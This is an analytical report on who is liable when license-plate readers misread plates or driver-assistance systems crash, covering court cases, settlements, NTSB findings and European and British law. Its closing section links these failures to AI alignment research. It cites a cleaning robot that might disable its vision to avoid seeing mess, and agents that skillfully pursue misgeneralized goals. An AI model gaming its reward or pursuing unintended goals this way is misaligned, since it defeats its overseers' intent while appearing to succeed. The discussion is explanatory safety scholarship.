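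The sheriff in Hofer's case gave a shorter version of this defense, saying that the deputies "followed procedure and acted appropriately" because someone had reported the car stolen. Drivers sometimes agree. Tim Esterdahl, writing in Pickup Truck Talk after his stop in Nebraska, blamed the plate reader and the police database, not the officer.

The police argument is convincing about the decision to stop a car. An officer looking at a confirmed record usually can't tell that it is out of date, and ignoring such records would let many thieves drive on. The argument is less convincing about what happens next. A driver who pulls over at once and follows instructions gives the officer new evidence, and the hotlist record doesn't show whether that driver is dangerous. The procedure may also be at fault. Hofer said court hearings revealed that the sheriff's academy taught cadets to treat every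 stolen vehicle as a high-risk stop requiring guns. If so, the deputies' defense that they followed procedure supports a claim against the department.

### Settlements and newer suits

Brian Hofer sued the deputies a month after his stop, alleging excessive force and a search without a warrant. During the stop, nearly half an hour had passed before any deputy tried to verify that his rental contract was genuine, according to Techdirt's *Deputies Sued After False ALPR Hit Leads To Guns-Out Traffic Stop*. Hofer settled the following August for $49,500, which he considered relatively low, according to KTVU's *Sheriff pays East Bay privacy advocate nearly $50K*.

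Aurora settled with Brittney Gilliam's family for $1.9 million in 2024, CBS News reported. Divided equally among the five people in the car, that would be $380,000 each, somewhat less than Green received and more than seven times Hofer's payment.

The settlement amounts fit the pattern in the court rulings. Hofer's car matched a theft record that police had no obvious reason to doubt, whereas a basic check would have cleared Green and Gilliam. But the harm also differed. Four of the five people in Gilliam's car were children, and video of her stop had caused a public outcry. Three settlements are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most. A settlement also ends a case without a court deciding who was at fault, so a driver who sues later has little to rely on.

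A suit against the city of Española, New Mexico, concerns the misread that led police to handcuff a 12-year-old, whose older sister was driving. CBS News reports the family's allegations but no ruling or settlement. As in Green's case, a camera got a single digit wrong and police restrained people they could have cleared by looking at the plate.

A month later, Española police held a 17-year-old at gunpoint on his way home from school. They had mistaken his car for one linked to a suspect in a string of armed robberies. The robberies gave them more reason to expect a weapon than a stolen-car alert would, but that might still not justify the force under the Ninth Circuit's approach. The men in *Washington* resembled suspects in nineteen armed robberies, and the court still found the force unjustified, partly because the men had cooperated.

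The Toledo and San Diego cases raise different legal problems because police took people to jail. In Toledo, officers would need to justify the police dog and the hours in custody separately from the stop, since a reason to pull a driver over doesn't automatically justify either. In San Diego, police had no plate to confirm, so any claim would depend heavily on whether a car's make and color, together with whatever else officers knew, gave them probable cause for three arrests. Prosecutors and judges usually also help decide whether someone stays in jail for a month, so the police may not be solely responsible for that.

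A woman in Cumberland, Rhode Island, has also sued her town for unlawful arrest. According to the Institute for Justice, officers had used a Flock photograph to try to identify the driver of a car they were chasing, and arrested the wrong person. The Institute's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision* (2026) explains that its own suit over Norfolk's cameras concerns tracking drivers without a warrant. The city's victory in that suit in January 2026 therefore does not settle anything about mistaken stops.

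### Who answers for a bad record?

The person who makes a mistake in a hotlist may work far from the officers who act on it. Hofer's rental car had been stolen in San Jose the month before his stop. KTVU found that either the police or the rental company then failed to report that the car was back. Sheriff's deputies in another county stopped him. In the Range Rover cases, an entry made in California led to stops in Minnesota and Nebraska.

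A driver who wants to hold the record-keeper responsible must first learn which agency made the entry, which took a journalist and his contacts at a carmaker some effort. Carelessness alone generally doesn't violate the federal Constitution, so it is hard to base a Section 1983 claim on a forgotten update. State law may allow a negligence suit, but many states limit such suits against public agencies. In *Chinaryan*, the plaintiffs sued the city, its police department and the officers, although the motor vehicle department had issued the wrong plates.

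*Green* and *Brown* together can therefore leave an innocent driver with little remedy for the stop itself. The driver has a claim against an officer who skips the check. But if the officer checks and the record is wrong, the officer probably has immunity, and the agency that could have corrected the record is difficult to hold liable. In that case, the driver may recover money only if police also used too much force.

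This also leaves agencies with little incentive to clean up their lists. The department that makes the stop bears the risk of a lawsuit, while the agency that left the record in place may never hear about the stop.

### The vendor's position

No vendor was a defendant in *Green* or *Brown*, and public bodies paid Green, Hofer and Gilliam. So none of these cases tested whether a company is liable for a misread.

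A Section 1983 claim against a vendor would be difficult because that law covers people who act with the authority of the state. The vendor could argue that it only sold equipment and that police decided whom to stop. The driver could instead try a product liability or negligence claim under state law, but would have to prove that a defect in the software caused the harm.

User terms matter for causation. If an officer ignores the instruction in Flock's policy to confirm a reading, the company can argue that the missing check caused the stop. The Ninth Circuit described Green's stop in much the same way, calling the officers' failure to compare the plates "the error that kicked off this regrettable sequence of events", even though the camera had already misread the plate.

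Flock reasoned the same way in its public replies in 2026, treating an alert as a lead for police to confirm. Its chief executive went further morally by apologizing, but an apology doesn't commit a company to pay anyone.

A warning makes a misread more forgivable, but this defense has limits because vendors also choose how their software matches plates and what it shows officers. After a stop like those of the two Range Rovers, a driver could argue that a safer design was available, such as a rule that flags extra characters. A jury might find loose matching reasonable for a search after a robbery but much less reasonable for a stolen-car alert that may lead officers to draw their guns.

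Cities can address this before a court rules on it. When they buy or renew a system, they can ask the vendor to report errors, correct known faults by a deadline and pay part of any settlement that results from a misread.

### How missing data protects everyone but the driver

A driver who sues a city for poor training or supervision usually has to show more than one bad stop. Earlier, similar mistakes are the best evidence that officials knew about a problem and did nothing. But police agencies rarely audit their plate-reader data, according to Techdirt, and Oak Park's regular error reports were an exception. Without audits or error reports, a city can call each wrongful stop an isolated accident, and the driver's lawyer may be unable to prove otherwise.

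Missing data on errors helps individual officers too. The Ninth Circuit thought Kim had more reason to check because San Francisco knew its cameras made mistakes. An officer whose department has never counted false alerts can more plausibly claim to have trusted the system. Departments that keep good records therefore take on a legal risk that others avoid. For example, Roseville's count of misreads would be useful evidence against the city if one of its officers acted on an unchecked alert.

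Lists compiled by outsiders provide only some of the missing evidence. The Institute for Justice's broader database of more than 200 incidents can show that a type of error is well known, but this is weaker evidence than proof that a particular department knew about its own errors.

Legislatures could require the records that lawsuits need. CBS News notes that plate readers have no federal legislative framework, so the rules depend on the state. In 2025, Virginia passed one of the more detailed laws, under which an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion. Before a stop, an officer must either confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database record or find independent grounds for suspicion. Police must also report each year on how they use the readers.

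Virginia's rule gives drivers a clearer standard than *Green*, where the city conceded the point. The comparison the rule requires would have caught the misreads in San Francisco and Sherwood, but it would not have helped Hofer, whose plate matched the record exactly.

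## Who answers for a driver-assistance crash?

Under partial automation, the driver is responsible for the whole trip, including when the software steers and brakes. Drivers who neglect that duty can face criminal charges, but the carmaker can also be at fault for the same crash. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned the driver two-thirds of the blame for a death and still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

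### Drivers in criminal court

Six months after the Philadelphia crash, the Pennsylvania State Police announced charges against the Mustang's driver. The charges include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, involuntary manslaughter, tampering with evidence and prohibited texting, according to NBC Philadelphia. The police also warned that nobody should ever rely on partial automation to drive by itself, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged with DUI homicide*. In March 2026 the case still had no trial date, according to Newsday.

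Her lawyer, who had not yet seen the criminal complaint, pointed out that Pennsylvania law requires "that the DUI caused the homicide". The Truth About Cars' *Drunk Driver Charged With Homicide, Defense Will Blame the Car* reports that he raised the possibility that the driving system had failed. The San Antonio crash supports this argument a little, because a sober driver in the same model had hit a stopped car eight days earlier. But prosecutors don't usually have to prove that drinking was the only cause of a death. Even if the driving system failed to brake, that is a weak excuse for a driver whose job was to watch for stopped cars. Some of the charges, such as involuntary manslaughter, also don't depend on alcohol.

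The best-known earlier prosecution followed a crash in Gardena, California, in December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway on Autopilot, ran a red light at 74 mph and killed two people in a Honda Civic. Prosecutors charged him but not Tesla. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

A driver is much easier to convict than a company. Police can test a driver's blood and search a phone within days. To convict a carmaker, prosecutors would generally have to show that it knew of a serious danger and recklessly ignored it, and most of the evidence would be in the company's own files.

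### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but he was pressing the accelerator and driving 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

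The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). In that order, Judge Beth Bloom allowed the case to go to trial.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the victims' side. The jury valued the harm at about $129 million, so Tesla owed about $43 million for its share, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

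Juries don't explain their verdicts, but the arguments they heard are well documented. The plaintiffs said Autopilot had three defects:

- Drivers could switch it on outside the roads it was designed for. Tesla's manual said to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on McGee's two-lane county road.
- It did too little to keep drivers attentive.
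- It did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane.

Tesla's main defense was that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking, and he later agreed that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He also knew that the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job.

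Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes, as long as each is substantial. McGee had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Bloom thought a jury could find that Autopilot's design had made him complacent. The ruling decided only that the question should go to a jury.

The argument about braking is the weakest of the three. Tesla (2025) said in its request to overturn the verdict that no car at the time could have stopped at that speed for an object off the road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for such objects would have caused more phantom braking. This is a real drawback, as Ford's reluctance to slow for stationary objects shows.

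McGee's record makes the argument about attention much stronger. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often then pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one chime away from a second. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

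A rule that suspended Autopilot for a week after three strikeouts would have kept him from using it for much of those three months. The engineer Missy Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought a later version of the software would probably have locked him out that day, but she conceded that she couldn't know whether he would have reached for his phone without Autopilot. So the evidence that Tesla could have acted is stronger than the evidence that acting would have saved Benavides Leon.

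Tesla also said that the plaintiffs' experts never identified a comparable 2019 car with all the features they wanted. But Tesla might have needed only one of those features. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already would not operate outside the roads it was intended for.

### Will the verdict survive?

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that those states' attorneys general filed a brief supporting the company in July. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since.

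The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis because the jury blamed the driver most. This isn't convincing, since a company can behave recklessly even when someone else is the larger cause of a crash. Tesla has a better argument. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of wrongdoing comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court ruled out punitive damages against Tesla over the Delray Beach crash, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical to the evidence here.

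Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The result depends on which figure the court multiplies:

| Compensation used for the cap | Maximum punitive damages | Total Tesla would owe |
|---|---|---|
| The full $129 million | $387 million | $243 million, because the award is already below the cap |
| Tesla's share, about $43 million | About $128 million | About $170 million |

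Tesla and the three states want the court to use the company's share if it allows any punitive damages at all.

Tesla has done better in some other cases. The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver in that crash had been drinking, and his side brought the suit. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot, which may have made jurors in their case less willing to blame only the driver.

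Since the Florida verdict, Tesla has settled several suits before they reached a jury. One concerned a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential, so other drivers can learn little from the settlement about what went wrong.

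### From complaint to recall

A lawsuit compensates particular victims, while a recall can change every car of a model. NHTSA's defect investigators first look for patterns in drivers' complaints, manufacturers' reports and crash records. If they find one, they open a *preliminary evaluation* (PE) and ask the manufacturer for its data. They then either close the case or upgrade it to an *engineering analysis* (EA), in which they may test vehicles, compare them with similar models and estimate failure rates. The prefix of the case number shows the stage. The Tesla phantom-braking case, PE22002, never got past a preliminary evaluation, while Honda's EA24002 reached an engineering analysis.

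If investigators find a safety defect, NHTSA can ask the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, the agency must complete a formal process, including a public meeting, before it can order one, and the manufacturer can then fight the order in court. Most manufacturers recall their cars voluntarily long before that. After its engineering analysis of how 3.2 million Teslas perform in poor visibility, NHTSA would have to take several more steps to force a recall, though Electrek describes the analysis as one step away from that.

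When NHTSA closes an investigation, it has decided not to pursue the matter for now. It may have found few injuries, been satisfied with a software update, or needed its staff for a more dangerous problem. To force a recall, the agency must be ready to prove an unreasonable risk to safety, and a real fault may not meet that standard. NHTSA can open a new case if it gets more evidence, and people can still sue after it closes the old one.

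A recall may not settle the matter either. NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its name could lead them to trust the system too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings and checks. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, and noted 20 crashes since the recall.

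NHTSA also opened a preliminary evaluation of Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024, after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

### What can the NTSB do?

The NTSB can investigate a crash and name its causes, but it cannot order a recall, write a regulation or fine anyone. Federal law also bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in a civil suit for damages. Its statement of *probable cause* is therefore a judgment about safety, and a court must decide liability separately.

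In both BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In San Antonio, it listed the failure of the Ford's systems to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors it listed included the driver's speeding and Ford's decision to let drivers use the system so far above the speed limit. The board also criticized NHTSA for missing a legal deadline to require technology that detects drunk drivers.

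The board made six new recommendations in March 2026. The letters in which the NTSB (2026) sent them out went to three recipients:

| Recipient | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Guidelines for partial automation, including top speeds that match what the systems can handle |
| NHTSA | Automatic messages that tell the manufacturer about serious crashes |
| NHTSA | Recording of whether partial automation was available and in use, along with alerts and faults |
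| NHTSA | Driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and recognizes a phone in the line of sight |
| Ford | The same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles |
| Ford | BlueCruise in new vehicles that works only with automatic emergency braking on and allows less speeding |

Both requests to Ford cover only new vehicles. Even if Ford agrees to both, a 2022 Mach-E could keep the monitoring rules in use during the two crashes.

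The NTSB asked for answers within 90 days, or by mid-July, but it couldn't require them. Before the board met, Ford said publicly that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that the car monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention, according to Newsday. That accurately describes the product's purpose but doesn't address the board's criticism that the monitoring missed two inattentive drivers.

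NHTSA has a mixed record on earlier NTSB requests. The NTSB judged NHTSA's work on driver-monitoring standards acceptable. But it closed three requests it had made in 2017 for better crash data, one to the Department of Transportation and two to NHTSA, as "Unacceptable Action". Carmakers can ignore the board too. Tesla did not respond to the board's 2017 recommendations, according to the Florida court's order.

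### Why crash data decides blame

American cars have an *event data recorder* that saves data such as speed and braking around a crash. Federal rules don't require it to record whether partial automation was on. In the BlueCruise crashes, investigators needed Ford's help to establish that the system was in use, because they had to get that information from the company's own computers.

Even with that help, they had no radar or camera readings from the San Antonio crash and only two seconds of readings from the Philadelphia crash. Another record from the San Antonio trip showed hands-off alerts and changes of driving mode, but it ended about five and a half minutes before the impact, according to the NTSB.

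Most crashes get far less attention than these two did. A local police officer can interview the driver, order a blood test and ask for phone records, but often can't find out whether the car detected the obstacle. When that evidence is missing, the driver's mistakes are the only ones anyone can prove.

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use shortly before impact. But the data Ford received from its cars did not directly show whether an airbag had gone off, so the company could learn of a crash late or not at all. The NTSB also found that manufacturers differed widely in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them, and it concluded that NHTSA's database is probably incomplete. A manufacturer that collects better data may therefore appear to have more dangerous cars than one that collects little.

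According to Electrek, an independent researcher in the *Benavides* case recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In August 2025 Tesla argued that the court had already found no bad faith in its handling of the data, and that showing the jury this evidence had been unfair. Two months later, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

Good records can also clear a manufacturer. After a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without that record, Tesla would have had a harder time rebutting a claim that the car had sped up by itself.

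### Is the driver a "moral crumple zone"?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can serve a similar purpose. When a system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for that situation.

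The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is probably the closest match among road crashes. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a street. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road. The NTSB blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticized Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

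The other cases fit less well:

| Crash | Consequences for the driver | Consequences for the carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Gardena, 2019 | Two years' probation | No criminal charges |
| Key Largo, 2019 | 67% of the fault | 33% of the fault and a $243 million judgment, under appeal |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Homicide charges | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |

The criminal cases fit the pattern Elish describes, in that only the drivers faced charges. But these drivers had considerable control over their cars. Each could have braked at any moment, and the Philadelphia driver had chosen to drink and speed. In the Key Largo case, Tesla faced a larger bill than the driver, McGee. His share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, but punitive damages brought Tesla's total to nearly three times that.

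A weaker form of Elish's argument holds despite these objections. The law still treats drivers as fully in control, but partial automation makes it harder for them to stay alert. A company can market the comfort of not having to steer and later blame the driver for relaxing too much. The system can also shut off with little time left for the driver to react. McGee's Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when he was about 150 feet away, with only a visual alert. Even the more attentive drivers in the NTSB's simulator example needed about that long to respond. McGee's real chance to prevent the crash came earlier, when he could have looked up.

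The theory is harder to apply to police officers who act on a false alert. They are the people closest to the machine, and Flock says an alert is only a lead, which puts the responsibility on them. They also have more control than a driver has in the last two seconds before a crash, since they can usually follow a car while they check its plate. Yet qualified immunity often protects them, and a public body usually pays any settlement.

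So how closely someone is involved with the machine doesn't reliably predict whether they will be held responsible. Legal protection matters more, and police officers have much more of it than motorists. Control of the evidence also matters, which gives a manufacturer an advantage over both its customers and the people they injure.

### New rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses this problem of evidence. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older cars remain under the 1985 rules.

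Under the directive, software is a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

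European law also protects bystanders, as the 1985 rules already did, by barring a manufacturer from reducing what it owes a victim because a third party, such as the driver, was also at fault. An injured driver who was careless can still receive less or nothing. If the Key Largo crash had happened in Europe and a court had found a defect, Tesla would have owed Angulo his full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the total would probably have been far smaller, because European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

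Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible for the driving, but only in cars the government has authorized as self-driving. While such a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how it drives. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must answer to the regulator for how the car behaves. The user must still take over when the car signals them to, but the signal must give them enough time to do so. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

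The Act gives no such immunity to people using driver assistance. It does ban marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary car can drive itself, which might have reduced the confusion over the name "Autopilot". Ford has offered hands-free BlueCruise on some British motorways since 2023. BlueCruise is still driver assistance, so a British driver who looks at a phone while using it and hits a stopped car can still be prosecuted.

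## Do these failures tell us anything about AI alignment?

In Sherwood, Arkansas, a license-plate camera misread an X as a Y. This error is almost no evidence about whether a future AI system will pursue the wrong goal. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and cameras would misread plates whether alignment turned out to be easy or impossible.

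### What makes a case evidence?

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

**odds after the case = odds before × (chance of the case if the claim is true ÷ chance of the case if it is false)**

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that very capable AI systems will tend to pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They think the probability of hearing about misread plates is 99% if the claim is true and 98% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so hearing about a misread raises their confidence in the claim from 50% to about 50.3%. Further misreads raise it even less, since anyone who has heard of one expects others.

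The same cases can be strong evidence about something else. Sherwood alone disproves the claim that requiring officers to check alerts always prevents wrongful stops. To find out how often officers skip the check, we need a sample that nobody chose for its failures. In Seattle's sample of 89 police reports, four showed no sign of a check. That result is about 8,600 times as likely if officers skip 5% of checks as it is if they skip 20%:

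**(0.05 ÷ 0.20)⁴ × (0.95 ÷ 0.80)⁸⁵ ≈ 8,600**

The Institute for Justice's list of wrongful stops can't be used to distinguish between those two rates, because its compilers searched for failures and would have found some at either rate.

We have to know which claim about alignment is at issue before we can weigh a crash or a wrongful stop as evidence. People who study such failures disagree about which claim that is, and partly about what "alignment" means.

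### Are they small alignment failures?

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argue that researchers can study AI accidents without imagining a superintelligence. They define an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system designed for a particular task, and they sort accidents by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, or the right one that is impractical to check often. Or the system may have learned from too little data, or from data unlike the conditions it now faces.

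"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. If they trained it in factories, it might use cleaning materials that are harmful in an office.

The documented failures fit this scheme quite well. Ford's five-second limit on looking away measured the wrong thing, and Tesla's cars may have braked because their software had not learned to handle certain shadows. Amodei and colleagues also warn that a safety check may "fail silently" if it depends on a trained system, and they give the example of a check that the route ahead is clear. Something very similar happened in Philadelphia, where the Ford's computer recorded a clear path even though a stopped car was ahead.

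They were less worried about systems that only make recommendations, since people can correct those. A plate reader is such a system, and the stops at gunpoint suggest this view was too optimistic, at least when the person who receives the recommendation is armed and acts on it within minutes.

Missy Cummings, the engineer and former NHTSA senior safety adviser who testified against Tesla in the *Benavides* case, connects cars to language models more directly. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she argues that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT. Both make statistical guesses from past data, and in her view neither understands the situation it is in. She gives phantom braking as an example of a failure nobody had anticipated.

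Another of Cummings's examples is a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco in March 2023. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear of the bus was. It also rejected data from the car's lidar, which had located the bus correctly. She concludes that developers can't train a model once and then leave it alone, because the world keeps changing.

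She only partly supports the view that these are alignment failures. She doesn't use the term, and she is scornful of people who think machines can already outsmart humans. Parts of her comparison are also out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human drivers, but other drivers later hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones. Developers also now train language models by rewarding them for results, not only by having them guess the next word.

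The best argument that these failures are relevant to AI alignment may be practical. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) pairs specific causes of this shift with specific problems in AI safety, and argues that researchers can adapt methods from one field to the other. If so, an engineer who trains a car to detect when its camera is unreliable may also help to make a language model indicate when its answers are unreliable. The methods could transfer even if phantom braking tells us nothing about how dangerous advanced AI will be.

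The view's weakness is that it is too broad. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of accidents they describe arise in almost any engineering discipline. A bridge that sways because its designers assumed the wrong load would count. If nearly every design error is a small alignment failure, we learn little about AI in particular from finding one in a car.

### Are they ordinary reliability faults?

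Alignment researcher Paul Christiano offers a much narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples for someone without realizing they prefer oranges is mistaken but still aligned.

Christiano adds that the question may not make sense for very weak systems. A plate reader has no concept of police officers, so it can't be trying to help or deceive them. He accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes problems he considers less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

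*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows how to tell a broken system from one with the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, usually by following an expert bot. The agent got stuck in one place when the researchers turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot around every obstacle and kept losing points.

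Shah and colleagues reserve the term *goal misgeneralization* for the skillful following. The agent kept its abilities in the new conditions but used them for something its designers didn't want, even though they had rewarded only the right behavior in training. It also scored lower than the stuck agent, which lost little by doing nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which reported the first experiments of this sort, gives the same reason for concern: an agent that pursues the wrong goal can use its competence to reach very bad outcomes.

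A misread plate resembles the failure of the agent that got stuck. The camera has no plan to cause more stops and no model of the people who oversee it, and a sharper image or checking which state issued the plate would prevent many of its false alerts. Some classifications of AI risk separate such errors from alignment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one that lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks as four separate areas.

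However, the boundary is less clear than this suggests. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues discuss a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. They think one can interpret this as goal misgeneralization, where the program's goal is to detect rulers. By the same reasoning, a car that brakes for shadows might have the goal of avoiding dark patches on the road.

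That interpretation fits the Teslas badly. Shah and colleagues look for a task that the system performs almost perfectly in the new conditions, and the Teslas must have driven past many shadows without braking. But other cases could be harder to judge. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often leads to plain incompetence in practice, and that observers can't know from a system's behavior alone what goal it has learned, if any.

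### Are they failures of people and institutions?

Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of AI in public institutions, thinks both of these views are misdirected. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, software and rules, and that nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. He writes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

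Plate readers provide unusually clear examples of both claims. In Aurora, the camera read every character correctly, and police still handcuffed children. In Roseville, most alerts were misreads, but the department reports that none of the misreads led to a stop. Both cases support Dobbe, because someone who equated safety with accuracy would have predicted the opposite in each city.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, tested the categories of Amodei and colleagues against actual accidents, including the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. That crash involved a neglected safeguard, as well as software that failed to recognize a pedestrian and a backup driver who wasn't watching. Uber's managers could check for inattention by reviewing how backup drivers behaved, but according to the NTSB they "rarely did so".

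Raji and Dobbe describe Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause of the crash. That overstates it somewhat, since the board also blamed the backup driver's inattention. But their main point holds: a written safeguard does nothing unless people use it. This applies to plate readers too, as Denise Green's case in San Francisco shows.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two classes.) They compare AI with disasters such as Chernobyl and the *Challenger* explosion, and find that people inside the organizations often knew of the hazard beforehand but did not act on it. In one example, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had performed well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

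On this view, a good score on an alignment benchmark is like a good score on a braking test. Kroll and colleagues consider such scores necessary but not enough to show that a system is safe in use. They recommend protecting critics inside a company from retaliation and giving them real influence over decisions, and they warn that critics without these create only an appearance of scrutiny.

Every accident involves people and organizations, though, so almost any accident can be explained afterward as a failure of the whole system. An accident then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence for that theory, like that of a misread plate. A better test is a prediction that could fail. For example, if the theory is right, police departments that publish their errors should make fewer wrongful stops than similar departments that don't, but nobody seems to have tested this.

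Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risks from hypothetical future AI, partly because they think such questions distract from harms in real systems. The record of plate readers and driver assistance can't justify rejecting those questions. It shows that institutions matter for the machines we have, but later machines could still bring new dangers.

### Testing the three views on Tesla and Ford

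Complaints about phantom braking in Teslas fell steeply after two software updates in early 2022, which is what we would expect from an ordinary fault. The drop also counts against a more worrying diagnosis, that the system was competently pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains that making such a system better at predicting the world may not help, and may even make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

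The fall in complaints is only modest evidence that the fault was poor reliability, because a designer can also correct a badly chosen objective with a software update. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose complaints had a 90% chance of falling if the fault was poor reliability and a 60% chance if the objective was wrong. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would move someone from even odds to 60% confidence that reliability was the problem.

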